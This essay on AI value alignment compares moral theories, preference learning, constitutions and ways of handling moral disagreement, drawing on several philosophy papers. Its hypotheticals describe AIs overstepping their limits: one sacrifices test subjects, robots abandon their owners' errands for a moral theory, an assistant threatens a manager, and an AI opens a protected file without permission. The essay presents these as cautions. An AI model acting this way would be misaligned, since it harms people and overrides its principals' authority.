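*How to specify an alignment target* divides the task by audience in a related way. People who define a target start with a high-level idea for themselves and those close to them, then write a specification that society in general can discuss, and finally encode it in a form suitable for training the AI. For the boat, the idea might be to clean up the ocean without hurting wildlife, and the specification might be to survey whenever the chance of animals is above 5.7 percent. The encoding could be just the scores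 +10, −60 and +6. The specification gives the public more to debate than three numbers, and the encoding is needed because nobody could train the boat on the idea alone.

The designers need to compare whole policies, and they can often do so by average results over the waters where they expect to send the boat. They can't consult the particular patches because the boat hasn't reached them yet. If they disagree about how much a turtle's death should count, they may also be unsure how to compare policies, and this can start the kind of regress that threatened Smith's ranking of guides.

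Overseers usually review actions afterwards, so they may know things that the boat didn't. Suppose an inspector is reviewing a thousand patches that the boat cleared after rating each at a 1 percent risk. If its estimates are right, about ten of those patches contained animals. If she treats each of the ten as an error and orders the boat to survey every time, she gives up about 3,300 points per thousand patches. But if she excuses every death because the boat couldn't have known, she will also excuse forty deaths, which would be strong evidence that its risk estimates are wrong. She needs to compare the record of what happened with what the boat's estimates predicted. *Admissibility Alignment* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this kind of monitoring, which treats alignment as a property of the whole distribution of a system's results.

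Other overseers have to answer before anything happens. The review suggests that it may be practical to build systems that recognise ethical dilemmas and defer to people. Suppose the boat does this and radios an operator to report a 20 percent chance of animals. She can't use "Do whatever will turn out best" any more than the boat could. But people can blame her for her answer, and it would be unfair to judge it by facts that neither she nor the boat had.

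## What the question means for proposals to align AI with values

The boat's operator needs a standard she can use, and so does any AI meant to act on human values. Most proposals for building such an AI name an ideal as the criterion but guide the system with a usable substitute, so the two can recommend different actions. Robinson's papers on moral disagreement discuss one group of these proposals. The comparisons below with the dispute over usable moral theories are not Robinson's.

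### Building in a moral theory

The most direct proposal is to choose a moral theory and have the AI act on it. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI is morally aligned only if it has a set of rules or heuristics that meets three conditions:

- Applicability: the rules can in principle determine how choiceworthy any action is in any context, and in practice the AI can at least approximate the answer with reasonable accuracy and speed.
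- Guidance: the rules largely steer what the AI does, so it is very unlikely to do something they strongly count against.
- Morality: the rules have a good claim to be called moral, for instance because they come from a plausible moral theory.

An AI that rated paperclip production above everything else, and acted accordingly, might meet the first two conditions but not the third. An AI that weighted moral permissibility at 0.2 and efficiency at 0.8 would fail the second.

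The applicability condition already allows the criterion and the procedure to differ, since the theory can be the criterion while an approximation guides the AI. But the approximation has to cover nearly everything the AI might do. Suppose an AI has four options, and its rules let it rate the first as fairly good and the second as fairly bad but don't let it rate the other two. If it ignores morality and chooses on some other basis, it won't be reliably moral. If it takes the first option because it's the best one it can rate, it may miss a much better one. The approximation also has to estimate *how* choiceworthy each action is, because an AI that could only identify the action most often ranked best could repeat the mistake of the plastic-clearing boat.

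An AI could meet all three conditions and still be unsafe, which for D'Alessandro means that it unduly harms or endangers people. A consequentialist AI might try to maximise expected utility by sacrificing many human test subjects. Someone could reply that the sacrifice must be justified if the AI is acting on the true morality. D'Alessandro answers that what is morally best may not be best all things considered, and that we won't be in a position to know that the AI is acting on the true morality. We would have to be confident that the rules are correct, that training instilled them, that the AI applies them correctly, and that its approximations are accurate where it can't apply them directly. If each of these four claims has an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent.

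The last two items on that list concern usability. Designers who swap a demanding theory for simpler rules make it more likely that the AI will apply its rules correctly, but less likely that the rules are correct. So a usable standard doesn't automatically make an AI more trustworthy.

D'Alessandro concludes that safety should come first when the risk of catastrophe is large enough. One reason is that people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction. Another, which D'Alessandro takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that we may owe our own species a kind of loyalty, even against a wiser and fairer judge. The first reason is more persuasive, because even people who would accept whatever the true morality requires should want to be sure that the AI has found it.

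Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines a world where flaming letters in the sky have convinced everyone that moral theory T is correct, and engineers find T easy to encode. The Jones family sends an AI aligned with T to do the weekly shopping. It never comes back, because T requires an agent without moral standing to help those in greatest need rather than run errands for comfortable families. The AI has gone off to build wells and weave mosquito nets, as has every other AI aligned with T.

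These AIs can use T without difficulty, so a standard can be both true and usable and still be a poor target for a shopping robot. Baum takes the case to show that morality is only one of the things we may want to align an AI with, along with the law, safety and the user's intentions, and that it isn't obvious morality should always override the others. A defender of T could reply that the Joneses have no legitimate complaint. But Baum also suggests that morality may permit people to build an AI that gives its owner's goals some weight, since it may not require people to be saints. If so, T could require the robot to dig wells while permitting the Joneses to own a robot that doesn't run on T. The question of what makes the robot's actions right would then be separate from the question of what its designers may build into it, even if we were certain of both answers.

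### Learning what people want

Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposed building a machine that aims to satisfy people's preferences but starts out uncertain what they are, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The machine treats people's behaviour as evidence of their preferences and chooses whatever has the highest expected value on that evidence. The criterion is what people actually prefer, and the guide is the machine's current estimate of those preferences. Smith's Hybrid Response to uncertainty has much the same structure, since the agent uses expected value in place of a criterion it can't apply.

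The uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to accept correction. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an assistant could delete a folder of old photos to free up space. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the owner would be pleased, which is worth 40, and a 40 percent chance that she would be upset, which is worth −30. Deleting the photos at once has an expected value of

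0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−30) = 12

If the machine asks first and deletes the photos only if she agrees, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24. A machine that was certain she wanted the photos gone would gain nothing by asking. For the same reason, a machine that is unsure whether its plan is good has an incentive to let people switch it off.

All this assumes that her answer matches her preference. The machine can use only her answer, which may be wrong if she is tired or has forgotten what is in the folder. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 24 − 36e, which is less than 12 when e is above one third.

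Developers have used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models on people's preferences. They fit a reward function to people's choices, then train the model to score well on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges both inferring preferences from choices and using preferences as the target.

Gabriel had already noted that many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. Even assuming that the simplest explanation is true doesn't rule out that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. The paper proposes assuming that people sensibly use their limited time and thought, so a machine should give more weight to choices they made after long deliberation. That would improve the machine's estimates, but preferences would still be the criterion.

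The objections to preferences as a target are more serious. One is that people sometimes have no preference for the machine to discover. Someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a secure country with no political freedom, may not prefer either option, and may not be indifferent between them. An AI that gives each option a single number will treat one as better or the two as equal, and could then steer people towards a life they had never preferred. This differs from the usual problem, where the criterion has an answer that the agent can't find, because here the machine's procedure produces an answer even though the criterion has none.

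Accuracy is also in tension with usability. A huge list of comparisons between possible histories of the universe might, in principle, record preferences with perfect accuracy, but according to the paper it would give "little to no action guidance" in new situations. A compact utility function is easier to use, but it doesn't represent the gaps in people's preferences, and some utility functions take too much computation to maximise. Finally, maximising expected utility is a way to satisfy preferences of any kind, and it doesn't determine which ones are acceptable.

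The paper proposes instead to align each system with standards suited to its role, so that an assistant would aim to be a good assistant. The assistant would still have to estimate what someone is trying to do and whether an action would help, but we often judge people in such roles by what they could have known. An assistant who deletes the photos without asking has done the job badly even if the owner turns out to be delighted. The standard for a role can therefore already be evidence-relative, unlike a standard of satisfying people's actual preferences.

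### Written principles

Developers can also give a model a written constitution that sets out desired behaviours and ethical principles, a method called Constitutional AI. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. The model criticises its own answers against the constitution and revises them, and the developers train it on the revised versions. An AI then evaluates further answers against the constitution, and the developers use these evaluations to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

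The constitution guides this training, but the finished model may conform to it without being guided by it. In another method, Deliberative Alignment, developers train the model to reason about written guidelines before it answers. The guidelines can then guide the answer, but each answer takes more computation.

Baum distinguishes "outcome alignment" from "execution alignment", which concerns how the system gets the result. An assistant that books the right restaurant table by threatening the manager achieves only outcome alignment. Baum holds that ethical alignment requires both, and understands execution alignment as acting for the right reasons. Baum also warns that systems trained to behave acceptably without reasoning explicitly about morality are fragile in new situations.

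Whichever method they use, developers have to decide how specific to make the text. Levine and colleagues discuss a town that bans noise after 10 pm. On New Year's Eve, every neighbour is invited to a party and consents to the noise. A police officer who hears the music but doesn't know about the consent could reasonably enforce the ban. A general principle, such as "do what everyone affected would agree to", would let the party continue, but the officer can't apply it correctly without asking every neighbour. She can apply the specific rule because it depends only on the noise and the time, but it gives the wrong result here because it ignores consent.

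Levine and colleagues want AI systems to use both a moral criterion and practical methods for making decisions. Under their contractualist criterion, the right solution is the one that rational parties would agree to if they had perfect information and unlimited time. Since nobody can usually work that out, the AI chooses from a set of easier methods. It can bring the affected people together to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, or apply a rule from an earlier agreement. It should choose the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the time and effort the method takes.

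They suggest measuring mutual benefit by multiplying together what each person gains. For example, suppose an AI needs a protected file whose owner, a research collaborator, is unreachable. The usual rule is not to open other people's files without permission. In a few cases, opening it would benefit both sides, with a gain of 8 for the AI's user and 5 for the owner, so the mutual benefit would be 8 × 5 = 40. In all other cases, a simulated negotiation would just confirm the rule. If simulating the negotiation costs 2 more than applying the rule, it is worthwhile when the chance of such an exception is above 2/40, or 5 percent. (The numbers are invented, though Levine and colleagues use a similar case.)

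The formula has a flaw that matters for guidance. Changing the units in which we measure a person's gains does not affect which arrangement has the largest product, but it can affect whether the AI should look for that arrangement. In units ten times as large, the gains would be 0.8 and 0.5 and the product 0.4. If the cost were still 2, the simulation would never be worth running. Designers would therefore have to decide how to compare people's gains with computing costs before the AI could use the formula. Levine and colleagues present it as only one way of formalising their proposal.

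Their experiment used a simpler version. They prompted four models to apply rules, simulate a negotiation, or first choose between these methods according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. A fourth prompt asked only for a decision. The main test had 120 easy cases, where rules and negotiation lead to the same answer, and 120 hard ones, where everyone benefits if the AI breaks a common rule. Applying rules took few tokens (the units of text that models produce) but had low accuracy on the hard cases. Simulated negotiation was almost always correct on both kinds but used the most tokens. When the models chose the method themselves, the results fell between these two. They mostly used rules for the easy cases and used negotiation more often for the hard ones.

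But the researchers had labelled the hard cases using the result of an imagined negotiation, so a prompt to imagine one was likely to score well. The experiment supports the claim that models can often tell when a rule is good enough more strongly than the claim that agreement is the right criterion. A simulation can also be wrong about the people in it. An AI might open the file because its simulated collaborator agrees when the real one would have refused, a mistake it could not make if it always waited for permission.

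### When people disagree about morality

Any of these approaches requires someone to choose a theory, a way of learning preferences or a text, and people will disagree about the choice. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* follows the philosopher John Rawls in treating reasonable disagreement as permanent in diverse, modern societies. In her own paper on moral disagreement, Robinson asks what an AI Decider should do about such disagreement.

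Some disagreements have an obvious kind of solution. If people disagree about whether a cinema is open, an AI system should look for the truth. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, it should find a compromise. For moral disagreement, Robinson finds three kinds of solution in the literature but no consensus about which to use.

Moral solutions apply a moral theory or set of principles and largely ignore who believes what. Russell, for example, argues for consequentialist machines. Another moral solution uses the principles people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Compromise solutions combine people's actual views, sometimes by voting. Freedman and colleagues, for example, asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority for a kidney, then converted the answers into weights for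 a matching algorithm. Epistemic solutions treat people's views as evidence about what is morally true.

The last two can lead to opposite decisions. Robinson imagines a dispute over a law requiring seatbelts, which some people think is morally required because it would save lives and others think is an unacceptable restriction of freedom. Suppose, with numbers that are not Robinson's, that 30 people in 100 think the law is required and 70 think it is wrong. A vote would reject it. An epistemic system might crudely treat the split as a 30 percent chance that the law is required. If going without a required law is a moral loss of 100, and imposing a wrongful one is a loss of 20, the expected losses are

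without the law: 0.3 × 100 = 30
with the law: 0.7 × 20 = 14

and the system would impose the law. But if wrongful interference with freedom counted as a loss of 45, the second figure would be 31.5 and the system would reject the law after all.

In an epistemic solution, the moral truth is the criterion and these probabilities and losses are the guide, so the system can go wrong if the probabilities or the losses are inaccurate. In a compromise solution, the criterion might be fairness, or it might be moral truth if many people together judge better than one. Robinson doubts that combining many people's judgments works as well for morality as for other subjects. If finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a vote may produce only a "folk morality".

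Robinson considers moral solutions weaker than compromise or epistemic ones, since a moral solution is implausible if it ignores the need for agreement and incomplete if it depends on it. People who agree on consequentialism, for instance, may still disagree about which version is correct. Robinson finds that neither compromise nor epistemic solutions are better in general, and proposes choosing whichever best minimises moral risk, which combines the chance of being morally wrong with what is at stake. An option that every plausible moral theory permits carries very little moral risk, while destroying the world in the hope that ending all suffering is the best thing one could do carries an enormous amount.

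Designers can't avoid moral risk altogether, because they have to decide which views to collect and how to combine them. Robinson calls these "morally risky design choices", and how risky they are depends heavily on the quality of the information. A compromise about healthcare based on people's Amazon purchases could be much riskier than an epistemic solution based on the views of moral philosophers. Better data for the compromise and worse data for the epistemic solution could reverse that order.

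Robinson acknowledges that this leaves open how to identify and weigh such choices. Someone nearly certain that preference utilitarianism is true will see little risk in building it into a machine, while someone who doubts it will see a lot. Both can accept "minimise moral risk" as their criterion, but they can't use it to settle their dispute. They are like the rescuers who wanted to save the most men but couldn't tell which gate would do it.

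People who disagree might look for a rule for handling their dispute, but they could disagree about that rule too. In Robinson's example, an AI Decider is unsure about the seatbelt law but confident that it should resolve the dispute by compromise. Then it learns that people also disagree about whether compromise is the right method. It could treat their views about methods as evidence, conclude that compromise is best, and settle on a small fine for not wearing a seatbelt. But people may object to using an epistemic method for that step. However many layers of disagreement there are, the system has to start with some method.

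In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson compares the regress that such disagreement creates for AI designers with the one philosophers face when they are uncertain about how to act under uncertainty. Robinson argues that philosophers' existing strategies stop the regress at points that are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and proposes a new strategy for AI designers as a better alternative.

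The complaint that a strategy is too difficult to implement is also a demand for usability, but it asks that designers, rather than the AI, be able to use the strategy. Someone could defend such a strategy as Bales defended act utilitarianism, by calling it only a criterion for where the regress should stop. But designers would then need a separate procedure for choosing a stopping point, and they would probably disagree about which one to use.
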